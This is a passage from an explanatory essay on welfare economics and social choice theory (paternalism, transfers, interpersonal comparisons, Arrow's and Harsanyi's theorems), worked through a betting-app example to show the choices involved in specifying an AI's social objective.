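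A defender of correction can answer the first part by using the bettor's own standards. Betting records show whether someone expected to lose less than they did, and limits that people set in advance show how much they wanted to bet when calm. The economist Robert Sugden and others reply that there may be no single set of true preferences to recover. The same person can set a limit on Monday and resent it on Saturday, and favouring Monday's choice is a value judgement. This is a good objection to correcting lapses of self-control, but a weaker one to correcting false beliefs, since hardly anyone wants to be wrong about how much they are losing.

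Making no correction is also a judgment, because it values the ignored loss at exactly zero. ACIL itself accepts that some people, such as children, may not be competent to choose freely. The remaining disagreement is about which adults make mistakes large enough to justify a correction, and how to identify them.

As for authority, a regulator can count a loss without banning anything. It could report −$5,000 and leave the app legal, or require the app to show bettors what they have lost. It could also let bettors set binding limits before they start, which Dulleck thinks anyone who believes people are rational would find hard to oppose. This reply works less well for an AI that optimises the total, because the AI acts on the number itself, whereas a regulator can weigh the −$5,000 against people's freedom to choose. The AI's designer would have to include that freedom in the objective or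 restrict what the AI may do to raise the score.

### Money that changes hands

The town's total leaves out the $200,000 a year that the heavy bettors lose, because the money counts as a transfer. The economists Douglas Walker and Andy Barnett defended this treatment in 1999. They define a social cost as something that reduces society's total real wealth, and a payment from a bettor to an operator does not reduce it. Walker applies the same reasoning to theft in *The social costs of gambling* (2007). He counts the resources that people use up because of theft, such as locks and police time, but not the stolen money.

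Much that is bad about gambling survives this test. The National Economic Panel lists treatment, regulation, industry lobbying and distress to families among the social costs that economists recognise, while excluding welfare payments, which take money from one person to give to another. Nor does the test make the betting itself costless. *Beyond the Limits of Recreation* (2012) recounts an argument that gambling only moves money around, so the time and energy of players and staff is a net loss. The Productivity Commission calls this kind of reasoning a "materialist illusion", because it ignores pleasure that leaves no physical product behind. A proper count needs the pleasure as well as the resources. For the app, with the heavy bettors at their informed value, it is:

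| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Light bettors' enjoyment (900 × $150) | +$135,000 |
| Heavy bettors' enjoyment (20 × $4,000) | +$80,000 |
| Running costs | −$140,000 |
| Harm to relatives | −$80,000 |
| **Total** | **−$5,000** |

This calculation leaves out the bettors' losses but gives the same result as before. The total falls from +$135,000 because the heavy bettors get $80,000 of enjoyment instead of the $220,000 that their spending implies. Someone can therefore accept Walker and Barnett's treatment of transfers and still conclude that the app does more harm than good.

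With debt, a transfer can easily be mistaken for a cost. Suppose a problem gambler owes $40,000 and similar people who don't gamble owe $15,000. By the National Research Council's reasoning, only the extra $25,000 could be due to gambling. If the gambler repays all but $10,000 of that, the cost to society is at most $10,000, plus the expense of courts and debt collection. The cost may be lower, because some of these gamblers would have defaulted anyway. Under Walker and Barnett's definition, even the $10,000 is a transfer from lender to borrower, and only the courts and debt collectors use up resources.

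Whether a payment is a transfer also depends on who has standing. The National Research Council gives the example of a riverboat casino in Indiana with customers from Illinois. Their spending is a gain for Indiana but only a transfer for the United States. Likewise, if the app's absent owners had no standing, the town's −$5,000 would become −$80,000.

The economists Earl Grinols and David Mustard, who are among Walker and Barnett's main opponents, distinguish a casino's profitability as a business from its profitability to society, which they measure by the casino's effect on households' utility rather than on total wealth. They also revived the term "abused dollars" for money that gamblers get from family, friends or employers under false pretences. Scientific American quotes their description of pathological gamblers who use up their own money, sell their possessions and then "borrow" from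 those close to them.

Suppose one of the town's heavy bettors lies to his brother to get $1,000 and loses it on the app. Walker and Barnett treat the brother's loss as someone else's gain. To count the $1,000 as a social cost, an analyst has to ignore that gain, much as Stigler gave no weight to criminals' gains from their crimes. This part of the dispute is about standing, or whose gains and losses count, and a definition of wealth can't resolve it.

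Critics have a better argument if they measure utility instead of dollars. Even if every dollar the brother loses reaches somebody else, he may lose more welfare than the recipient gains, especially if he is poor and the recipient is rich. Lisa Cameron, who strongly agreed with the panel's proposition, objected to gambling partly because it moves resources from the most vulnerable people to the wealthy. A transfer leaves total wealth unchanged, as Walker and Barnett say, but it can still change total welfare. In the betting-app total, the brother's loss and the recipient's gain cancel out only because every dollar has the same weight.

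### Counting only the harms

Some studies avoid these arguments by listing harms and adding them up. *The social cost of gambling to Victoria*, from the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation, covers financial costs, emotional and psychological harm, damage to relationships, lost productivity and crime. Such studies have good reason to put a value on distress. The Productivity Commission points out that the pleasure of gambling and the misery it causes both deserve a value, but only the pleasure has a market price, so a count based on prices alone would leave out the misery.

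A list of harms can show how large a problem is, or whether a new rule has reduced it. It can't show whether an activity is worth having. The simplest version counts all the money that bettors lose and all the harm to relatives, but none of the enjoyment and none of the money that the treasury and the owners receive. For the app this gives

290,000 + 80,000 = a cost of $370,000.

Studies that count only benefits make the opposite mistake. The National Research Council describes "gross impact" studies that add up a casino's revenue, jobs and taxes and pay little attention to costs. By that method, the app's $140,000 of running costs would count as income for the town, even though most of the staff and equipment could have been producing something else.

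| What counts, with relatives and owners included | Total |
|---|---|
| Heavy bettors at face value ($11,000 each) | +$135,000 |
| Heavy bettors at informed value ($4,000 each) | −$5,000 |
| Heavy bettors given a light bettor's enjoyment ($150 each) | −$82,000 |
| Harms alone, including all money lost | −$370,000 |

An AI told to minimise the harm tally would close the app even if the town had no heavy bettors. The 900 light bettors would still lose $90,000 a year between them, and the tally would count that as a cost even though each of them is $50 better off overall. The same method would count the price of every cinema ticket as a cost to the town.

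## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Every total for the betting app has added one person's dollars to another's, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same amount of welfare to everyone. Without that assumption, a designer needs another way to judge whether a bettor gains more than a relative loses. Such judgements are called interpersonal comparisons, and since the 1930s many economists have held that they are impossible or even meaningless.

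### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known version of the doubt that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Suppose Ann wants betting in her town to be as open as possible, and Ben, whose brother can't stop betting, wants a ban. Ann's choices can show that she prefers open betting to a cap on stakes, but not that she gains more from it than Ben loses, because nobody experiences both her gain and his loss. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reports that Robbins considered such comparisons "purely normative", with no scientific content.

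Robbins did not conclude that people should stop comparing one person's welfare with another's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their disagreement as "very slender". He thought an economist could still recommend taxing the rich to help the poor, as long as everyone understood that the advice was partly ethical.

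How doubtful comparisons of welfare between people are depends on what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are harder to justify if welfare is a feeling that only its owner can have than if it consists of objective goods. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, are less worried about feelings, since similar brain states could justify comparing them. They find more difficulty with the view that people are better off when they get what they want, because it gives each person a separate ranking and nothing to connect it to anyone else's. But they take it as given that some comparisons are true. If a donor gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, the donor loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain.

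If comparisons between people's welfare are value judgements, as Robbins held, an AI's designer still has to make those judgements or find an acceptable rule that works without them.

### What rankings alone can settle

Arrow's theorem, which led Korinek and Balwit to fall back on a partial ordering, is about procedures that rank a society's options using only each person's own ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

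- Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: it produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

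Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting fails to give an ordering, because majority preferences can run in a circle, as they did in the ring of 20 options. Giving each option points for its place in each ranking avoids circles but breaks independence. A voter who moves open betting from below the cap to above it widens the points gap between the ban and the cap, even though they still rank those two in the same order.

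The obvious suspect is the missing information about intensity. Within one person, economists can measure intensity by offering gambles. Suppose Ben finds the cap exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a ban and a 40 per cent chance of open betting. The cap then lies 60 per cent of the way from his worst option to his best. Ann finds it as good as an 80 per cent chance of open betting and a 20 per cent chance of a ban. These utilities fit their answers:

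| | Ban | Cap | Open betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **100** | **68** | **10** |

The ban has the highest sum. But the gambles determine only the relative spacing of the values within each row, so Ann's answers fit 0, 160 and 200 just as well. Those values multiply her scale by 20, which makes the sums 100, 220 and 200, and the cap wins. Multiplying her scale by 50 gives sums of 100, 460 and 500, so open betting wins. The ban wins for any multiplier below 5, the cap between 5 and 30, and open betting above 30.

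In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strong each person's preferences are does not avoid Arrow's result unless people can also be compared with one another. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short argument for this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Independence requires the procedure to rank two options using only information about those two. For the ban and the cap, that leaves two numbers for Ann, 0 and 8. Stretching and shifting her scale can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, so only the order is usable, and Arrow's theorem applies again. The gambles also showed that Ann's gain from ban to cap is four times her gain from cap to open betting. But using that fact to rank the ban against the cap requires information about a third option, which independence forbids.

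### Rescaling without changing the ranking

Sen's result relies on a requirement called informational invariance, under which two sets of utility numbers that describe the same facts must produce the same social ranking. In the same way, switching from inches to centimetres shouldn't change which of two tables is longer. For welfare, whether a rescaling preserves the facts depends on which comparisons between people are possible. If we allow more comparisons, fewer rescalings preserve the facts, so more rules meet the requirement.

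| What we can compare between people | Rescalings that must leave the ranking unchanged | Rules that become available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and shift for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels (who is better off) | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Ranking by the worst-off person |
| Differences (who gains more) | One multiplier for everyone, a separate shift for each person | The sum |
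| Levels and differences | One multiplier and one shift for everyone | Both of these |
| Levels, differences and a shared zero | One multiplier for everyone, no shift | Both, plus some rules that give extra weight to the worse off |

To use the sum, we need to know how Ann's unit of utility compares with Ben's, whereas to use the worst-off rule, we need to know which of them is worse off. On the original numbers, the worst-off rule picks the cap, where the lower of the two utilities is 8, compared with 0 under the ban or open betting. If we add 200 to each of Ann's utilities, Ben becomes the worse off under every policy, with 100 under the ban, 60 under the cap and 0 under open betting, so the rule picks the ban. The same shift raises every sum by 200, so the sum's ranking doesn't change.

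Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, questions whether a rule for adding up welfare must satisfy invariance. Sen had noticed that doubling everyone's utility numbers could mean either that everyone has twice as much welfare or that the unit has halved. Invariance treats these cases alike. Nebel argues that the arbitrariness of units doesn't justify ignoring a real doubling of welfare, and that we can reasonably reject the principle behind the requirement, though he thinks satisfying that principle counts in a theory's favour. If he is right, the table excludes too many rules. But a designer with a row of numbers for Ann and another for Ben still has to know how their units are related before adding the numbers together.

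A designer could try to infer how Ann's utility scale relates to Ben's from society's past decisions. That doesn't work if society maximises a weighted sum, because giving Ann's original scale a weight of 20 has the same effect as multiplying her utilities by 20 and giving them a weight of 1. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that the weights and utilities can often be separated under other rules. For example, society might partly maximise the average and partly protect whoever is worst off. Its trade-offs then change when Ann and Ben swap places as the worst-off person, which shows where society treats them as equally well off. If society's decisions follow such a rule, the designer could learn which comparisons society makes, but not whether those comparisons are right.

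### Giving everyone the same range

A simple way to put people on one scale is to set each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Ann's utilities become 0, 0.8 and 1, and Ben's become 1, 0.6 and 0. The sums are 1 for the ban, 1.4 for the cap and 1 for open betting, so the cap ranks first. The method needs only the answers to the gambles, and it gives everyone the same maximum influence, like a vote.

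However, equal influence is unfair if people have different amounts at stake. If betting is a pastime for Ann and a threat to Ben's home, the method still treats the gap between her best and worst options as equal to the gap between his.

The results also depend on which options are listed. Suppose we add a subsidised jackpot, worth 100 to Ann on her original scale and 0 to Ben. The jackpot becomes Ann's best option, which moves her other rescaled utilities closer to zero.

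| | Ban | Cap | Open betting | Jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0.68** | **0.1** | **1** |

The ban now beats the cap by 1 to 0.68, although neither option has changed and neither person feels differently about them. The method can use intensities only by breaking independence, so whoever writes the list of options can influence the result. An AI that generates its own options could reverse a ranking by adding an option that nobody would carry out.

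Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. This makes little difference here, although it is meant to reduce the influence of one extreme option by no longer letting that option set the end of the scale by itself. With the original three options, equal variance multiplies Ann's scale by about 9.5 relative to Ben's, and the cap wins. Adding the jackpot cuts the multiplier to about 1.04, so the jackpot narrowly wins and the ban again ranks above the cap. Unlike the 0-to-1 scale, variance also changes when two nearly identical caps are listed as separate options.

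Greaves and Lederman sketch an even simpler method, which compares people by where each option falls in their rankings. Adding up the places gives the ban, the cap and open betting the same total, because Ann and Ben rank them in opposite orders.

A designer could try to stop new options from shifting the scale by fixing the list of options in advance to cover every life a person might lead. But people's best options may then differ greatly in cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who is happy with cheap food to someone satisfied only by caviar. Each would score 1 with their preferred diet, but it isn't obviously fair to treat them as equally well off. An AI maximising these scores would also count a shortage of caviar as a serious loss.

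### Money and equivalent income

A dollar is the same unit whatever options are on the list. If Ann would pay $3,000 a year to have open betting instead of a ban, and Ben would pay $2,000 for the reverse, Ann's preference counts for more when measured in dollars. But Ben may offer less only because he has less money. Economists who wanted to avoid interpersonal comparisons proposed testing whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman point out that this test amounts to assuming that an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's welfare, however rich they are, which they call highly implausible.

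In the betting-app example, suppose an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to an owner on $500,000 as to a light bettor on $50,000. The owners' $75,000 then counts as $7,500. With the heavy bettors counted at their informed value, the total falls from −$5,000 to −$72,500. But choosing one tenth is itself an interpersonal comparison, and it cannot be derived from the money figures.

Equivalent income accounts for more of what people care about. The designer picks reference conditions for everything except income, such as a town with no betting. A person's equivalent income is the amount that would make them as well off under those conditions as they are now. A heavy bettor's relative who earns $40,000 and suffers harm worth $2,000 has an equivalent income of $38,000. A heavy bettor with the same earnings and a loss of $6,000 at informed value has an equivalent income of $34,000. The designer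 can then give priority to people with low equivalent incomes instead of treating every dollar alike.

This method also breaks independence, since it depends on what people would find just as good as their present lives. The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks independence is too strict. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people have different baskets of fruit. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask how they would feel about swapping, even if nobody has proposed a swap. He recommends a weaker condition, under which society's ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either one.

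The choice of reference conditions is harder to justify. Suppose the town bans betting, Ann earns $50,000 and Ben earns $49,000. Ann would be just as well off with $47,000 and open betting, while Ben would need $53,000 to put up with it. Ben is worse off if the reference is a ban ($49,000 against $50,000), but Ann is worse off if it is open betting ($47,000 against $53,000). We can't tell from their preferences which reference to use.

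### Imagining another person's life

John Harsanyi thought that preferences could provide the missing comparison if people ranked whole lives, including the lives of others. For example, Ann might prefer being Ben under a ban, with his tastes, to being herself under a cap. Philosophers call this an extended preference. It compares how well off the two people are, and extended preferences over gambles could also compare their gains and losses.

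If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences would give us a common scale. Harsanyi argued that everyone does, because differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing. He thought people would agree about which life to prefer once the description of each life included those causes. The philosopher John Broome answered with the case of Olga, who values understanding more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Olga can know exactly what made a banker love banking and still prefer an academic's life, while Neil can know just as much about the academic and still prefer the banker's. Describing the causes of people's preferences therefore doesn't ensure that they agree about which life to prefer.

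In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) concludes that we could not compare people's well-being if preferences were our only evidence about it. He takes this as a reason to allow other evidence. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* recounts a related objection from Daniel Hausman, who argues that Harsanyi needs laws connecting people's preferences and circumstances to some impersonal measure, and that no evidence could establish those laws.

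Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of handling the disagreement has a serious cost. One is to accept people's extended preferences as they stand. Suppose that Ann and Ben each prefer policy P to policy Q for themselves. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ann under Q than Ben under P, and rather be Ben under Q than Ann under P. Respecting all these preferences produces a circle:

Ann under P > Ann under Q > Ben under P > Ben under Q > Ann under P.

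If we keep the comparisons that everyone agrees on, we can break the circle only by overruling what Ann or Ben wants for their own life. That defeats the purpose of basing welfare on preferences.

We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept Ann's ranking of her own possible lives and Ben's ranking of his, though people could still disagree about how her life compares with his. To justify this deference, Greaves and Lederman consider a principle that makes two lives incomparable whenever rational, informed people rank them in opposite ways. Under this principle, one person who regarded education as harmful could prevent a life with more education from counting as better than an otherwise identical life with less. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) look for other ways to combine conflicting extended preferences and encounter a theorem related to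 Arrow's. They suggest that the most promising way around it is again to give up independence.

The last possibility is to define rationality so that fully informed, rational people must agree. This makes the account circular, because which life is better depends on which life rational people prefer, and whether people are rational depends on whether they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics.

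Matthew Adler defends a revised version of Harsanyi's idea in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, but he too writes that welfare economics has no agreed way to compare one person's welfare with another's. The objections to Harsanyi's idea seem strong enough that a designer shouldn't treat one person's extended preferences, or an AI's guess at them, as a measurement of everyone's welfare.

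### Asking people how satisfied they are

In life-satisfaction surveys, people rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. The answers are cheap to collect and don't depend on a list of policies. To average them, we have to assume that a step from 3 to 4 is as large for Ann as a step from 7 to 8 is for Ben, and to compare how well off Ann and Ben are, we have to assume that a 7 means the same to both.

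Pivato is cautious about comparing people's reports of their own happiness because people adapt to their circumstances and judge their lives partly by comparison with those around them. A slave might report being happier than a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire, yet we might hesitate to say the slave has the better life. Similarly, a gambler's wife who has lived with debt for ten years might give her life a 6. If an AI maximised average scores, helping her might then add little to the total it was maximising.

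Using the median grade instead of the average removes the assumption that the steps between grades are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions when the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out this possibility. But this way of avoiding Arrow's impossibility result depends on people using the grades in the same way. If their thresholds for "good" may differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies. A survey therefore cannot establish that people's answers are comparable, because it has to assume that they are.

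### Settling for rough comparisons

Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Almost anyone can answer that without an exact scale for comparing their welfare. Sen proposed allowing a range of weights for each person's welfare, and ranking one option above another only when its weighted sum is higher whichever weights in those ranges are used. This ranking is incomplete, but it ranks more pairs of options than the Pareto principle does.

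Pivato argues that people already make rough comparisons across different minds. Someone deciding whether to get an education or undergo psychotherapy has to compare future selves who may have different tastes and beliefs. The argument is suggestive, though people can remember their own past selves and have no such memory of being someone else. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) extends the approach to changes in welfare. If we can judge that some changes are bigger gains than others, those judgements limit which utility scales are acceptable. One policy then ranks above another if its total gain is larger on every acceptable scale.

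For Ann and Ben, two such judgements are enough to choose a policy. Suppose the town agrees that moving from the ban to the cap helps Ann more than it hurts Ben, and that moving from the cap to open betting hurts Ben more than it helps Ann. On the original numbers, Ann's multiplier must then be between 5 and 30, and the cap is the best option throughout that range. If the town could agree only that the multiplier was between 2 and 20, it could still rule out open betting, because the cap is better for every multiplier below 30. But the ban and the cap would remain unranked, leaving an AI with the same kind of gap as Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering.

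A rough comparison can also settle the sign of the betting-app total. Suppose only that an extra dollar is worth at least as much to a poorer person as to a richer one, and that the treasury's dollars count the same as the light bettors'. If we count the heavy bettors at their informed value, the total can't be higher than −$5,000, because the largest losses fall on people earning $40,000 and any adjustment makes those losses count for more or the owners' profit count for less. If we count them at face value, the total starts at +$135,000 and the same assumption doesn't settle the sign. Giving the owners' dollars no weight reduces the total to +$60,000, and also doubling the weight of dollars for people earning $40,000 brings it to zero.

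## Rules for combining individual welfare into one total

Even if the town has put the utilities of Ann, Ben and every other resident on one scale, an AI acting for the town still needs an aggregation rule, which turns those utilities into a single score. Two designers who agree about how the betting app affects every resident can still disagree about whether to allow it if one adds up the utilities and the other looks only at the lowest.

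### From the sum to the worst-off person

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility:

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility, so a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. This is the rule's main attraction. The main objection is that the sum does not depend on how welfare is distributed. If a town can give everyone a utility of 2, or give half its people 3 and the other half 1, the sum is the same and the rule treats the outcomes as equally good. Utilitarians have a reason to prefer equal incomes, since an extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's. But once this effect is included in the utilities, utilitarians see no further reason to make the utilities themselves more equal.

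Defenders of the priority view, which Derek Parfit named, think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. They add up transformed utilities:

W = g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(Uₙ),

where g is concave, meaning that it rises with utility but ever more slowly. The usual choice of g follows the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on inequality:

g(U) = U^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ln U when γ = 1.

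The number γ sets how strong the priority is. An extra unit of utility for someone at 1 counts 3^γ times as much as an extra unit for someone at 3, which means equally when γ is 0 and nine times as much when γ is 2. The formula requires positive utilities and a meaningful zero. Critics ask what could justify one value of γ over another, and they object that a society following the priority view may turn down a risk that every member would take.

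As γ grows, the ranking gets closer and closer to maximin, which looks only at the person who is worst off:

W = the lowest of U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ.

The philosopher John Rawls is the best-known defender of this idea, though he applied it to goods such as income and opportunity, and to a society's basic institutions rather than to single policies. He argued that people choosing a society without knowing their place in it would want the worst place to be as good as possible. The standard objection is that, under this rule, even the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everybody else.

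Maximin treats two outcomes as equal whenever the worst-off person does equally well in both, even if everyone else does better in one of them. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Leximin is awkward for an optimiser because no single numerical score can reproduce its ranking when utility can vary continuously.

The Nash product multiplies utilities instead of adding them:

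W = U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying together the utilities of two people who are bargaining, with each person's zero set at what they would get if the talks failed. Under this rule, doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving the other's. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the product ranks outcomes just as the priority view does when γ is 1.

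| | Everyone has 2 | Half have 3, half have 1 | Half have 5, half have 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, for each pair of people | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Product, for each pair | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Priority view with γ = 2, for each pair | −1 | −1.33 | −1.2 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The product ranks 2 for everyone above a split where half the people have 3 and half have 1, but below a split where half have 5 and half have 1. The priority view with γ at 2 still ranks equality above the 5 and 1 split. Leximin ranks the 5 and 1 split above the 3 and 1 split, while maximin ranks them equally.

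The product of people's utilities is useful when nobody knows how their units compare. On the original scales for Ann and Ben, the product is 0 for the ban, 8 × 60 = 480 for the cap and 0 for open betting. Multiplying Ann's scale by 20 multiplies every product by 20, so the cap ranks first whatever her unit is. But the ranking depends heavily on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 200 to each of Ann's utilities changes the products to 20,000, 12,480 and 0, and the ban then ranks first. The product is also zero if anyone's utility is zero, however well everyone else is doing, and two negative utilities give a positive product.

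Whether maximin permits the betting app depends on whether the bettors' relatives have standing. Here, how well off people are is measured by equivalent income, with no betting as the reference, and the heavy bettors' spending is valued at face value. Without the app, the lowest income in the town is $40,000. With it, the heavy bettors rise to $41,000. If the relatives have no standing, the lowest income that counts goes up, and maximin permits the app. If they do have standing, the lowest falls to $38,000, and maximin rejects it. Giving the relatives all of the treasury's $75,000 wouldn't change that. Each would receive $1,875 and still be $125 short, and under maximin that shortfall outweighs the gains of all 920 bettors and the owners.

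### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, the utilitarian who refused to count malicious preferences, proved in 1955 that some modest-looking conditions leave a weighted sum as the only possible rule. The conditions concern prospects, which are outcomes that may involve risk:

- Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
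- Society also ranks prospects by the expected value of some score W.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

It follows that, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

for some fixed set of weights a₁ to aₙ.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which requires the same score for any two prospects that give everyone the same expected utilities. W can therefore depend only on those utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between prospects x and y. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between their utilities for x and y. Society's score is also an expected value, so it is halfway between the scores for x and y. The same reasoning applies at any other odds. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. If we add the Pareto principle, we can choose positive weights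 for everyone.

Other rules can choose an option that everyone likes less. For example, suppose Ann and Ben can have either a coin toss that gives one of them a utility of 3 and the other 1, or a certain 1.9 each. Both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 2. An AI that maximises the expected product scores the toss at 3 and the certain option at 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61, so it picks the certain option. With suitable numbers, the same happens for every γ above zero.

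The AI could multiply the expected utilities instead. That gives 4 for the toss and 3.61 for the certain option, so the AI prefers the toss, as Ann and Ben do. But it then values the toss at 4 even though either result is worth only 3, which breaks the condition that society ranks prospects by expected value.

### Do the theorem's utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in 1991 objected that none of this shows that society should maximise total welfare. The theorem's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose we could measure Ann's welfare separately, perhaps as an amount of happiness, and found her indifferent between a certain welfare of 4 and a coin toss between 0 and 16. The toss would give her 8 on average, so she is cautious about her own welfare. Her choice fits expected utility if her utility is the square root of her welfare, because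 the certain option then has a utility of 2, which equals the toss's average of 0 and 4. If everyone is like Ann, Harsanyi's formula adds up the square roots of people's welfare, which is the priority view with γ at one half.

John Broome replied in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we have no clear idea of amounts of good apart from how we weigh them against each other, and that choices under risk are one of the main places we weigh them. Hilary Greaves argued in 2017 that words like "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity. On her view, using Harsanyi's utilities is a legitimate way to make such words precise, so it is a mistake to ask whether those utilities match some truer measure.

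How well these replies work depends on the theory of welfare. Hedonists think Ann's evening contains a certain amount of pleasure whether or not she ever faces a gamble, so for them the objection stands. People who think welfare is getting what you want have no quantity separate from preferences to appeal to, so they should find the replies fairly convincing.

Harsanyi's theorem also needs care where people choose badly, because its conditions are about preferences. If a designer applied them to the heavy bettors' unfiltered choices, the sum would include the bettors' mistakes. Adler separates the Pareto principle from the premise that filtered preferences show what is good for a person.

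### The theorem as an argument about an AI's goal

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on coherent extrapolated volition, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for humanity. Its author argues that if the AI ranks prospects by expected utility and respects every unanimous preference, it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. An AI with a separate term for equality would therefore sometimes act against everyone's preferences. The author thinks the term is unnecessary because equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect.

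An AI that always respects unanimous preferences can't have preferences of its own, even about things nobody else cares about. Suppose nobody cares whether the AI paints its servers blue or green, but the AI strongly prefers blue. It must choose between blue paint with a small chance of a bad harvest and green paint with the same chance of a good one. Everyone else prefers green, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still picks blue.

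Each person's weight must also stay the same across issues. One commenter on the essay imagines that Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Suppose a designer tries to be fair by doubling Bob's weight on prostate cancer and Alice's on breast cancer, since those diseases mostly affect men and women respectively. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, although both Alice and Bob prefer the breast cancer cure. A designer who gives people extra weight on whatever affects them most could make this mistake without noticing.

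Other commenters rejected the premises. Real people don't rank prospects by expected utility, so the AI would first have to work out what they would want if they did, which brings back the problem of correcting people's preferences. The essay also assumes a fixed population whose preferences don't change.

A deeper objection is about fairness. Suppose one agent wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that had to leave neither agent worse off in expectation than if they fought would prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to either result for certain. No AI that ranks prospects by expected utility can have that preference. The essay accepts leaving some agents worse off. This is consistent, but it gives those agents a reason to stop anyone from building the AI.

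Someone who accepts every premise still has to choose the weights. Robert Nozick's hypothetical "utility monster" gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising a plain sum would give it everything. The essay's author suggests multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. The theorem allows this, but it equally allows a designer to do the same to the relatives' utilities. With Ann and Ben, a weighted sum can favour any of the three policies, depending on Ann's multiplier, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the town should choose. It does give a strong reason not to add an equality term to utilities that already reflect people's attitudes to risk.

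### Weighting dollars by income

When the effects of a policy are in dollars, economists often choose the weights by income:

weight = (reference income ÷ income)^η.

The exponent η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same, and if η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Utilitarians can accept these weights because the weights convert dollars into utility. Supporters of the priority view would want weights that fall faster as income rises, since they also give extra weight to the utility of people who are badly off.

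In the betting-app example, take $50,000 as the reference income, set η at 1 and give the treasury's money a weight of 1. The heavy bettors and the relatives, on $40,000, get a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. The owners, on $500,000, get 0.1. With the relatives and owners counted and the heavy bettors at face value, the total is

45,000 + (1.25 × 20,000) − (1.25 × 80,000) + 75,000 + (0.1 × 75,000) = +$52,500,

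compared with +$135,000 before weighting. At informed value, where the heavy bettors lose $120,000 between them, the total falls from −$5,000 to −$122,500. Other values of η change the figures less than one might expect:

| η | Weight at $40,000 | Weight at $500,000 | Total at face value | Total at informed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +$135,000 | −$5,000 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.1 | +$52,500 | −$122,500 |
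| 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.05 | +$43,600 | −$143,500 |
| 1.4 | 1.37 | 0.04 | +$41,000 | −$150,400 |

If the town counts the heavy bettors' spending at face value, the total stays positive until η reaches about 3.1, so for this app, how the town values that spending matters more than which η it picks.

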